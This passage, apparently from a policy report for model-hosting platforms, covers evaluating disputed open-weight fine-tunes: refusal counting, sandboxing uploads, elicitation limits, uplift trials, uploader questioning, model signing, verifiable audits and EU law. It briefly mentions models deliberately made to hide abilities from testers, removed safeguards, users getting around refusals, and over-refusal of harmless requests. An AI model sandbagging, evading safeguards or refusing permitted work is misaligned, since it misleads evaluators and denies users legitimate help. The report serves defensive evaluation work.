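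They also tried the method on 40 models that developers had fine-tuned for fields such as coding, biology and finance, which is closer to a host's situation. The errors grew only slightly. However, they warned of larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones, and a model fine-tuned narrowly on one dangerous subject might show this pattern.

Later work has been less encouraging. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 questions for each new model. Picking questions at random and adjusting the score using earlier models' results did better than most methods that choose questions carefully. This approach reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the share of correct answers as the score.

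But the adjustment works only if the new model resembles the earlier ones. When the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods did no better than the plain average. A method that Zhang and colleagues introduced still beat the average, but only modestly.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports a similar weakness in predicting a model's scores on whole benchmarks from its scores on a few others. The method fails when no model in its data has a similar pattern of strengths. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that researchers have found open models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. A host most needs accurate scores for models like these, which are the least likely to resemble the ordinary models used to make the prediction.

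*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested short versions of WMDP's biology test on 29 models. It measured how closely each short version's ranking of the models matched the full test's, with 1 meaning the same order. When a program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, 78 questions scored 0.90, compared with 0.86 for 78 random questions. Fixed lists chosen in advance by five different methods scored between 0.81 and 0.87, at best slightly better than random selection.

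Even 0.90 is less useful to a host than it sounds, because ranking a varied group of models is easier than finding a small difference between a parent and its child, and 78 questions are too few to find that difference. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest running the full benchmark when it is short or the evaluation is a one-off. For a model with 8 billion weights that answers in single letters, a shortened test would save the host less than a minute. Shortened tests make more sense when each answer is long, or when a complainant has listed 500 models and the host needs to decide which to examine first.

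### Counting refusals separately

A refused question usually counts as a wrong answer, which can make removing a model's refusals look like adding knowledge. Suppose a parent model refuses 50 of 1,000 questions but would have answered 35 of those 50 correctly. A derivative with the same knowledge but no safeguards answers all 50 and gets those 35 right. The comparison shows 35 questions that only the derivative answered correctly and none that only the parent did. By the coin-toss calculation, this is overwhelming evidence of a gain, even though the derivative has no more knowledge than the parent.

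The host should record refusals separately and compare knowledge only on the questions both models answered. It can also look at the probabilities each model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, which often reveal a preferred answer even when the model would have refused.

Refusals may be only a small problem in ordinary knowledge tests. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of WMDP's biology questions and 1.7% of its chemistry questions, and the other three models refused none. Refusals were a more serious problem in the hacking challenges, where gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out. Meta calls these "soft refusals" and thinks they may help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. The biosecurity group SecureBio compared another model with others on a protein design task before that model's release. It had to correct for different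 refusal rates, and the large number of refusals limited what it could conclude.

A complaint about missing refusals needs a different test, in which the host sends the same harmful requests to both models and counts how many each declines. This takes few prompts because the differences are usually large. The refusal rates of Sokhansanj's altered and unaltered models differed by about 60 percentage points, while a rate measured with 50 prompts has a margin of error of at most ±14 points. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 requests chosen at random from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench ranked models almost as the full set did, with an agreement of 0.92.

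The parent's refusal rate matters as much as the derivative's, because many open models refuse little to begin with. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 52 models received dangerous biological questions. The most cautious refused almost all of them, but no open-weight model refused even half. A derivative that refuses only 30% of such questions may therefore be as cautious as its parent.

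The host should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused nearly everything would look very safe. For example, Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. A person should read some of the replies, because damaged models can produce nonsense, which an automatic grader may count as either refusal or compliance.

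### Running an untrusted upload safely

Before running any of these tests, the host has to load a file that may contain malicious code. The host should scan the file first and prefer weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and labels but no programs. Some repositories also include the uploader's own code to run when loading the model. The host should not run this code by default, and if the model won't load without it, somebody should read it first.

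The test machine should hold no passwords, access keys or user data and have no connection to the systems that run the platform. The host can copy the model and the questions onto it, disconnect it from the internet, run the test and then erase the machine. Renting a machine makes this easier, if the rental company's terms allow the work.

A knowledge test only produces text, so an isolated machine is usually enough. An agent test is riskier because it executes the model's commands. Its target must be a deliberately vulnerable machine that belongs to the host, on a closed network with limits on time and processing. A host that can't provide this shouldn't run any agent tests.

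Refusal tests carry a different risk, since a model that complies may write something harmful. The host can reduce this risk by cutting replies short, but it will then misjudge models that begin with a warning and then answer. Only the people handling the complaint should be able to read the replies. After they check the grading, the host can delete the text and keep the counts, the settings and the exact version of each model, which is enough for someone else to repeat the test.

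## What a low score does not show

Suppose the fine-tune with 8 billion weights does no better than its parent in an afternoon of testing. This result doesn't clear the model, although the uploader will probably say it does. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring the ability out, and the score looks the same either way. A working exploit, by contrast, is hard to explain unless the model can write exploits, so short tests can support a claim of danger more easily than they can refute one. Even well-funded evaluators have this problem. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability.

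### What more effort brings out

Weak prompting is the simplest cause of a misleadingly low score. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices used several leading models to solve biology problems. The models often scored higher when the researchers gave them the questions directly, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. A reviewer who writes a test prompt in a hurry could underestimate a model for the same reason.

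The software around the model can affect its score even more. In Japan's tests, changing three settings raised GLM-5.3's average almost fourteenfold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, cites a similar 2024 finding by the evaluation group METR that better elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than switching to a newer version of the model did.

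Models also do better with more computing time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They let six leading models process far more tokens per attempt than published tests usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
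| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large averages combine widely different results from different models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains don't show that the models had reached their limits. McFadyen and colleagues attribute small gains to their own test procedure and say that other tools or software might produce larger ones.

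Extra attempts raised scores on all five tests. The average score rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro between a model's first answer and its best one. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. An attacker can get this kind of feedback by running an exploit and seeing whether it works.

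McFadyen and colleagues also used results from ten models that had five attempts at each of 71 hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit. At the speed assumed earlier for the quiz, running a model with 8 billion weights through the same challenges would occupy a host's only graphics processor for about a month if the model used all its tokens on every attempt.

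A small model might not benefit as much. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earliest, and in a long simulated attack the oldest one seemed to have reached the limit of its ability. The host should therefore worry more about a low score from a derivative of GLM-5.3 than about one from a small model, although the study didn't include small open models.

A model can also score low because it was tested without tools it could use in practice. When O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions about biological threats, the models did well if they were given the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. A test without the abstracts would have measured only what the models remembered. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model with a search tool may give limited extra help, because a person could use the same tool without the model.

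A thorough test of downloadable weights would also include further training. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology tasks while letting it browse the web, and on hacking challenges while letting it run code. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developers had reported such a test before release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that an auditor who only sends prompts and reads replies can't assess what the model could do after somebody modifies it.

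People can also deliberately make a model hide an ability from testers, and a quick test may not reveal it.

### Refusals, compression and the wrong questions

Counting refusals as wrong answers can also lower a score. Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on a long virology task. This fairly measures how much help a model gave, but not what it knew. Refusals may not stop a user for long. In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

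A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) scores models on biology prompts with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones. A model scores zero if it refuses 80% of both. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the comparison, but its J was close to zero.

Compression is a problem when the host can fit only a 4-bit copy of an upload on its machine. The evidence on how much ability this costs is mixed:

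- *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites tests in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found no statistically significant loss in four coding agents.
- In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a model with 30 billion weights mostly lost less than 4 points on reasoning tasks at 4 bits, while one with 4 billion lost far more on a mathematics test. Losses were larger at 3 bits.
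- *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 76 compressed versions and found that the damage also depends on the model's size, the compression method and the task.

A 4-bit copy is probably good enough for a multiple-choice quiz, unless the model is very small. It is riskier for agent tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, compression made a coding model with 7 billion weights succeed less often on its first try and rely much more on running its code and trying again. Its final accuracy barely fell, but a tester who allowed only one try could have concluded that the model had become much worse.

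The test may also measure factual knowledge when the danger lies in carrying out a task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that helping with biological weapons, for example, may require interpreting images and using tools. A low score on a factual test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's practical skill than about its knowledge.

### When a high score misleads

A model can score high without being dangerous, for example because the questions were in its training data. Zhang, Knight and colleagues discovered that a few participants in their study had found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and they stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. The same pages could be in the training data of a model trained on text from the web.

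A model can also exploit the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 WMDP biology questions as guessable, and random guessing by three models would explain only about 20 of them. Automatically written quizzes can be easier to exploit. *RippleBench* (2025) generated over 350,000 questions from WMDP's biology topics, and C was the right answer to 44.1% of them, so a model that always chose C would look fairly knowledgeable.

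Such shortcuts largely cancel out when the host compares a derivative with its parent, because both models see the same options. They don't cancel out if fine-tuning taught the derivative to take tests. To check for this, the host can borrow a method from O'Brien and colleagues, who measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when tested this way. If a derivative's gain disappears when the host removes the options, it has probably learnt how to take multiple-choice tests rather than more biology.

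### What novices gained from capable models

Even if a model has real knowledge, it may not help the person who asks for it. Researchers call this help "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change that access to AI causes in what people can do.

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus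 from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Given these results, a very large benefit is unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

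A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that the models' mistakes were partly responsible. On one task, by the original count, 56 participants with models had asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among those who had a chance was 41%, not 21%. Lack of practical skill seems to explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a current model.

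Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on the experience of scientists at SecureBio rather than on a trial, but their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a complaint about biological risk just because most users have never worked in a laboratory.

The gains were much larger when people worked only on a computer. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Only 57 people took part, but even the bottom of that range is a large effect. For a host, a high score is therefore more worrying in a cyber complaint than in a biological one, provided the test measured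 practical skill, because a hacker can do most of the work on a computer.

Few uplift trials test whether one downloadable model helps more than another, which is what a host needs to know. Reflection AI ran such a trial before releasing Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, without knowing which, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory, but a small host couldn't run even a trial this limited.

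### How much a result should change the estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result supports or weakens a claim:

likelihood ratio = chance of this result if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of this result if it is not

A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way. Suppose a quick test raises an alarm for 40% of dangerous derivatives and 5% of harmless ones. An alarm then has a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8. A pass has a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which is much closer to 1, so a pass is weaker evidence than an alarm.

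If the host initially gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio for each result gives odds of 8 to 9 (47%) after an alarm and 0.63 to 9 (6.6%) after a pass. The table shows the same calculation for a worse test and a better one, also with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Dangerous models that the test catches | Ratio for an alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm | Ratio for a pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
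|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18% | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 40% | 8 | 47% | 0.63 | 6.6% |
| 90% | 18 | 67% | 0.11 | 1.2% |

With the worst test, a pass lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point. Poor prompts, missing tools and short time limits all make a test more like this one. Leaked questions and format shortcuts instead make an alarm weaker evidence of danger. If the middle test raised an alarm for 20% of harmless models, the ratio for an alarm would fall from 8 to 2.

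Running more tests helps only if they miss dangerous capabilities for different reasons. Three passes on the middle test would bring the 10% down to 2.7% if the tests' errors were independent. But multiple-choice quizzes all fail to measure practical skill, so a second and third add little. The host would learn more from having the model attempt the task named in the complaint a few times.

There seems to be no published figure for how often a quick test misses a dangerous derivative, so any probability a host announced would be a guess. The tests can support a statement such as "We found no gain over the parent on these tests," but not "The model is safe," which somebody with better software could soon disprove. The host should list the tests, the exact version and precision of each model, the number of attempts, any tools the models had, and the smallest gain it could have detected. If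 the parent is itself dangerous, the host should say so next to the result, because a derivative of GLM-5.3 can show no gain and still write exploits.

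## Questioning the uploader

The person who uploaded the fine-tune with 8 billion weights knows things that an afternoon of testing won't reveal, such as what data they trained it on. They also have a reason to lie, because an honest answer might get the model removed. The host should ask mostly for facts it can check, and trust the other answers only to the extent that the uploader would lose something by lying.

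### What to ask

"Is your model dangerous?" is a poor question, because nearly everyone will answer no. These questions are harder to dodge:

| Question | Where the host can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which models did you start from, and what did you do to them? | The weights and configuration files |
| What data did you train on, how much, and where did you get it? | Linked datasets, training logs, the model card |
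| What did you make the model for? | Its name, its built-in instructions, the uploader's posts elsewhere |
| Which tests did you run, with what settings and results? | A rerun of some of the questions |
| Which harmful tasks have you seen it do? | Advertising, discussions among users |
| Who are you, and who else worked on this? | Earlier uploads, an email from an employer's address |

The uploader's answer about parent models is useful even before the host checks it, because the host can then compare the upload with one model instead of dozens.

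The question about training data matters most for a suspected hacking model, and the model's page will rarely answer it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.1% of models declare their training datasets in the field meant for them. The uploader's answer is especially useful if the parent model's developers left out hacking-related data. For example, Hugging Face told a US government agency in 2024 that the developers of StarCoder 2, a coding model, had removed known malware from its training data to make the model harder to adapt for misuse.

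If the uploader names a dataset, the host can test whether the fine-tune predicts text from that dataset better than the parent model does. Training on a dataset normally has this effect, so the test can support the claim that the uploader used it, but can't show that they used nothing else. For a stronger check, the host can ask for the data and training settings and repeat the fine-tuning. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which proposes standard descriptions of how people fine-tune models, estimates that a full audit of its own examples takes minutes to hours of compute, and concludes that getting access to the data is harder. Some uploaders will have good reasons to refuse, such as a client's confidential records, and the host could then accept a description and a small private sample.

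A reviewer can easily compare the purpose an uploader states with how the uploader publicises the model, including on other sites. Gorwa and Veale recount that Yannic Kilcher explained how he had made GPT-4chan in a nineteen-minute video subtitled "This is the Worst AI Ever". A reviewer who watched it would have learnt the model's training data and purpose without writing to him. If an uploader tells the host that a model is for defensive research but sells it elsewhere as a break-in tool, the advertisement is better evidence, because the uploader wrote it before anyone complained.

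An admission is usually more credible than a denial, since it goes against the uploader's interests. But uploaders who boast about a model to advertise it, like the makers of the GLM-5.3 derivative that supposedly wrote ransomware, may be exaggerating. Most uploaders volunteer nothing about risks. In the collection that Erfan and colleagues examined, 9.8% of models came with a safety risk assessment.

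A language model could make the first comparison between an uploader's answers and the repository's files. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a tool that drafts model cards from a repository's files, then has several language models check each section against the files it cites. The same kind of check would catch answers that contradict the files, but not a false answer that matches a false file.

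### What a lie would cost

An uploader's answer is evidence that a model is harmless only if uploaders of dangerous models are less likely to give it than uploaders of harmless ones. Suppose that 95% of people with harmless models would deny having used hacking data, and so would 80% of people with dangerous ones. Using the likelihood ratio from the previous section, a denial has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. It would lower a 10% chance of danger to 8.6%, which hardly justifies emailing the uploader.

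Suppose the host instead asks for the same denial under the uploader's real name, and 70% of people with harmless models and 20% of people with dangerous ones agree. If the uploader signs, the ratio falls to about 0.29 and the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 3.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the form of a statement can matter more than its wording. One drawback is that refusing to sign raises the chance of danger to about 23%, even though 30% of people with harmless models also refuse.

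An uploader risks little by lying in an unsigned model card. If the host finds the lie, the uploader usually loses an account at worst, and can open a new one in minutes.

Requiring uploaders to tick a box confirming that they have described the training data truthfully helps a little, because a lie then becomes a breach of contract. Few hosts would sue a stranger in another country over this, but they can remove the model for the false statement, which may be much easier to prove than a dangerous capability.

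An uploader whose identity the host has verified has more to lose by giving false answers. A university laboratory could lose its reputation, and a freelancer could lose clients. An anonymous uploader who has shared useful models from the same account for several years also has something to lose, so a host can get part of the benefit without verifying identity. Knowing who the uploader is only makes their other answers more believable, since even a well-known company can be wrong about its own model.

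The strongest of these statements is the counter-notice in US copyright law, which an uploader sends to get removed material restored. Section 512(g) requires the uploader's name, address and telephone number, consent to be sued in a US federal court, and a statement under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* reproduces Hugging Face's clause, under which uploaders must provide "detailed and accurate information" and the company checks whether the counter-notice meets the legal requirements. If the counter-notice meets them, the host can stop judging the dispute, and it restores the material unless the claimant goes to court in time.

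A host can't simply copy the copyright takedown process for dangerous capabilities. The threat of perjury comes from the statute, so the same words on a company's form would probably carry no such penalty. The complainant would also have no equivalent lawsuit to bring, so the host would still have to settle the dispute itself. A photographer knows whether they took a picture, but an uploader may not know whether a model can write exploits. The host should therefore ask for firm statements only about what the uploader did, such as "I trained this model on these three datasets and no others."

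Complainants should also have to make a specific allegation and vouch for it. Hugging Face's copyright clause requires them to confirm that their information is truthful. Shang and colleagues, who design a test for disputes over whether one model descends from another, expect the accuser to supply evidence, on the principle that "he who asserts must prove". If a host sends out questionnaires before it has a specific allegation, anyone can file a one-line complaint and make a rival spend a week answering questions.

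### What a digital signature adds

Cryptographic signing can tie a statement or a file to whoever made it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which works for models of any size.

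The signer's computer calculates a hash of every file in the model, including configuration files and any datasets the signer wants to cover. It then lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

Many hobbyists would lose or leak a key, so the tool can also use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that account that is valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log helps a company notice if an insider releases a model in its name.

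The host can verify the signature on upload, and users can check it again after downloading. According to the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program checks that the signature is valid, recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the signed list. The person checking must also say whose signature they expect, because an impostor can validly sign a model with their own account.

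A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. If someone trains a model to write ransomware and signs it, the signature will still be valid. Google (2025) notes that the guarantee depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Even then, it covers only where the model came from.

A signature on the model's files is useful in a dispute. It can show that the account's owner uploaded the model, rather than someone who had stolen the password, or that the files under complaint are the ones an outside evaluator tested. It doesn't carry over to derivatives, because fine-tuning changes the files. The maker of a derivative has to sign the new files, and that signature doesn't prove which model the derivative was made from.

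Build records are meant to fill that gap. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean's proposal to the signing project, distinguishes a signature from two other records. A provenance record describes how somebody built the model. A bill of materials lists what went into it, such as datasets and parent models. The project could store all three in the same signed format, but provenance records are still only planned, according to *signing ml artifacts*, a guide to the method. Sharif's draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force notes that the common formats for bills of materials include no cryptographic check of what they list.

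The value of a build record depends on who writes it. If a training service automatically records which dataset and base model it loaded, and signs the record, the uploader would have to deceive or break into the service to falsify it. If the uploader trains at home and writes the record, as most hobbyists would, it is no more reliable than a signed model card. A host can't treat a missing signature as suspicious yet, because few platforms expect one. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write the signing standard, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

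### Proving that a test took place

An uploader may claim to have run a test that the host lacks the compute to repeat. Researchers are pursuing two ways to make such claims checkable.

The first runs the test inside secure hardware, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the model's owner and the auditor each sent encrypted files to such a machine. It ran the test and produced a certificate, signed with the hardware maker's key, that tied the score to the hashes of the model and the test. Anyone could check the certificate. Because the questions stay encrypted, an evaluator could test an upload on private virology questions without showing them to the uploader or the host.

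The prototype was slow and expensive because it couldn't use a graphics processor. It ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, at 1.84 tokens a second and $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. At those rates, the 300,000-token quiz described earlier would take nearly two days and cost about $17. An ordinary graphics processor ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

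Newer graphics processors have their own secure mode, which avoids most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that the ordinary mode processed text 18% faster than the secure mode with a model of 7 billion weights, and 21% faster with one of 30 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of only 1% to 3% on a later generation of chips, with models of up to 397 billion weights, but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Everyone who relies on such a certificate has to trust the hardware maker.

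The second approach relies on mathematics instead of trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. A host already has the weights, so it doesn't need the secrecy, but checking a proof can take far less computing than repeating the test.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that also prevents the model's owner from tuning the model to the test. The auditor decides what to measure, and the owner publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the owner runs the model on it and sends the score with a proof. For a passage of 512 tokens, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These totals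 are sums of separately measured parts of the calculation, using synthetic inputs, so a complete run on a real model could take longer.

Proving the answers to a thousand questions would take about a day and a half at 131 seconds each, compared with little more than a minute to run them without proofs. Agent tests can use millions of tokens, so proving them is far from feasible. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older method needed 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B. The paper's alternative takes milliseconds, but its proofs are about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

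*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the training itself and could in principle show that an uploader made an adapter the way they described. Producing a proof took 122 to 249 seconds for models with up to 13 billion weights. If each proof covers one training step, as it appears to, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days.

A certified score has all the weaknesses of the test. If the uploader used poor prompts or chose an easy quiz, the proof shows only that the model got a low score on a bad test. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate is not "a broader guarantee about a model's safety". These methods would be most useful to a host if a trusted evaluator designed the test and the uploader paid to run it. Until uploaders can do that easily, a host is better off repeating part of the test itself when the disputed model is small.

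### What EU law requires of people who modify models

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of a general-purpose model's "provider" include writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. When a developer uploads its own model to somebody else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The host might therefore ask the developer for these documents.

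Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's capabilities, generality, or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Few uploaders come anywhere near this. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes it on 100 million:

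original: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

threshold: one third of that = 2.4 × 10²³

fine-tune: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸

The hobbyist has used about 1/50,000 of the threshold. On one graphics processor running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, the fine-tuning takes about 13 hours, and reaching the threshold would take 76 years. If the uploader can't find out or estimate how much computing was used to train the original, the threshold under the guidelines is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk. Even the lower figure is about 7,000 times what the hobbyist used. Merging models and removing refusals can involve almost no training.

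The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to its *General FAQ*. An uploader whose modification did qualify would have to document only that modification, and for most open-source models would need just a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data. The summary might help with a complaint about hacking data. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities.

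The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether people will complain about the change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by type instead. Light fine-tuning would count as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking as substantial. The proposal would probably cover many models whose safeguards have been removed, but it isn't the Commission's rule. For now, a host that wants answers from an ordinary uploader has to require them in its own terms of service.

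### Poor answers and honest hobbyists

Formal duties don't guarantee informative answers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched about two million model cards on Hugging Face and found 1,012 that mentioned the Act. In 955 of these, the uploader addressed compliance or who was responsible for it, usually in a sentence or a short paragraph. Some said that users were responsible for complying. Few explained what anyone had done to comply. One uploader said a model was outside the rules because its training had used too little computing, and cited the Act for the threshold, which actually comes from the Commission's non-binding guidance.

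If the platform required a safety statement, uploaders would probably submit generic text, since they can copy a paragraph or have a language model write one in seconds. Asking for particulars helps because a specific claim, such as "I trained for three epochs on 40,000 support tickets", can turn out to be false, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test.

Many uploaders can't answer the host's questions, especially those who only compress or merge other people's models. The form should offer "I don't know" as an option, and the host should treat it as neutral. If the host penalises it, uploaders will learn to guess. When an uploader is passing on someone else's model, the host should ask where it came from and send the remaining questions to that source.

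Anonymous uploaders are harder to question because they risk little by lying, and some will never reply. But people have ordinary reasons for anonymity, such as an employer who dislikes side projects or a government that watches researchers. Requiring public identification from everyone would put off honest hobbyists, and a determined criminal could still borrow or buy an identity. A host could instead let a trusted third party confirm that an account belongs to a real person without passing on the name.

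Complaints can themselves burden uploaders. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions in which users alleged breaches of the AI Act. One person opened ten of them, and other users reported that person for spam in three of those. A company can pass such messages to a lawyer, but a student who maintains a model in the evenings may just delete the model. The host can limit this burden by waiting for a specific allegation, filling in what it already knows from the files, and asking only the questions that could change its decision.

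Despite those limits, asking is worthwhile because it takes only an email and some reading, and a truthful answer about the parent model or the training data can save days of work. The uploader might also point out that the complainant has the wrong model, or fix a misleading description. Even a false answer can be useful if the host catches it, since it is grounds for removal and a reason to doubt the uploader's other answers.

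The host should give the uploader a deadline to reply, perhaps two weeks for a complaint that isn't urgent. If the uploader doesn't reply, the host should decide from the files, the published evaluations and its own tests. It should treat the silence as weak evidence at most, because the uploader may no longer check their messages.

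## What malware repositories have learned

While the host waits for the uploader's reply, people can still download the model. Sites that distribute software have long had the same problem with malware and with exploit code, which attackers and defenders both want. Several have published their procedures, and a few have published results.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In early March 2021, Microsoft released emergency fixes for four flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange Server, its email software. A week later, the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code demonstrating an attack, known as a proof-of-concept exploit, on GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it.

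According to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, GitHub said it removed the code because it exploited a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively using. Jang said that publishing the code would prompt organisations to install the fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also argued that such code can be the incentive they need. Other analysts replied that some small organisations can't install fixes quickly.

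In *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable objected that GitHub's removal of the exploit code stopped defenders from studying it while attackers continued to break into Exchange servers. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reports that copies remained on rival sites such as GitLab, so anyone who knew where to look could still get the code.

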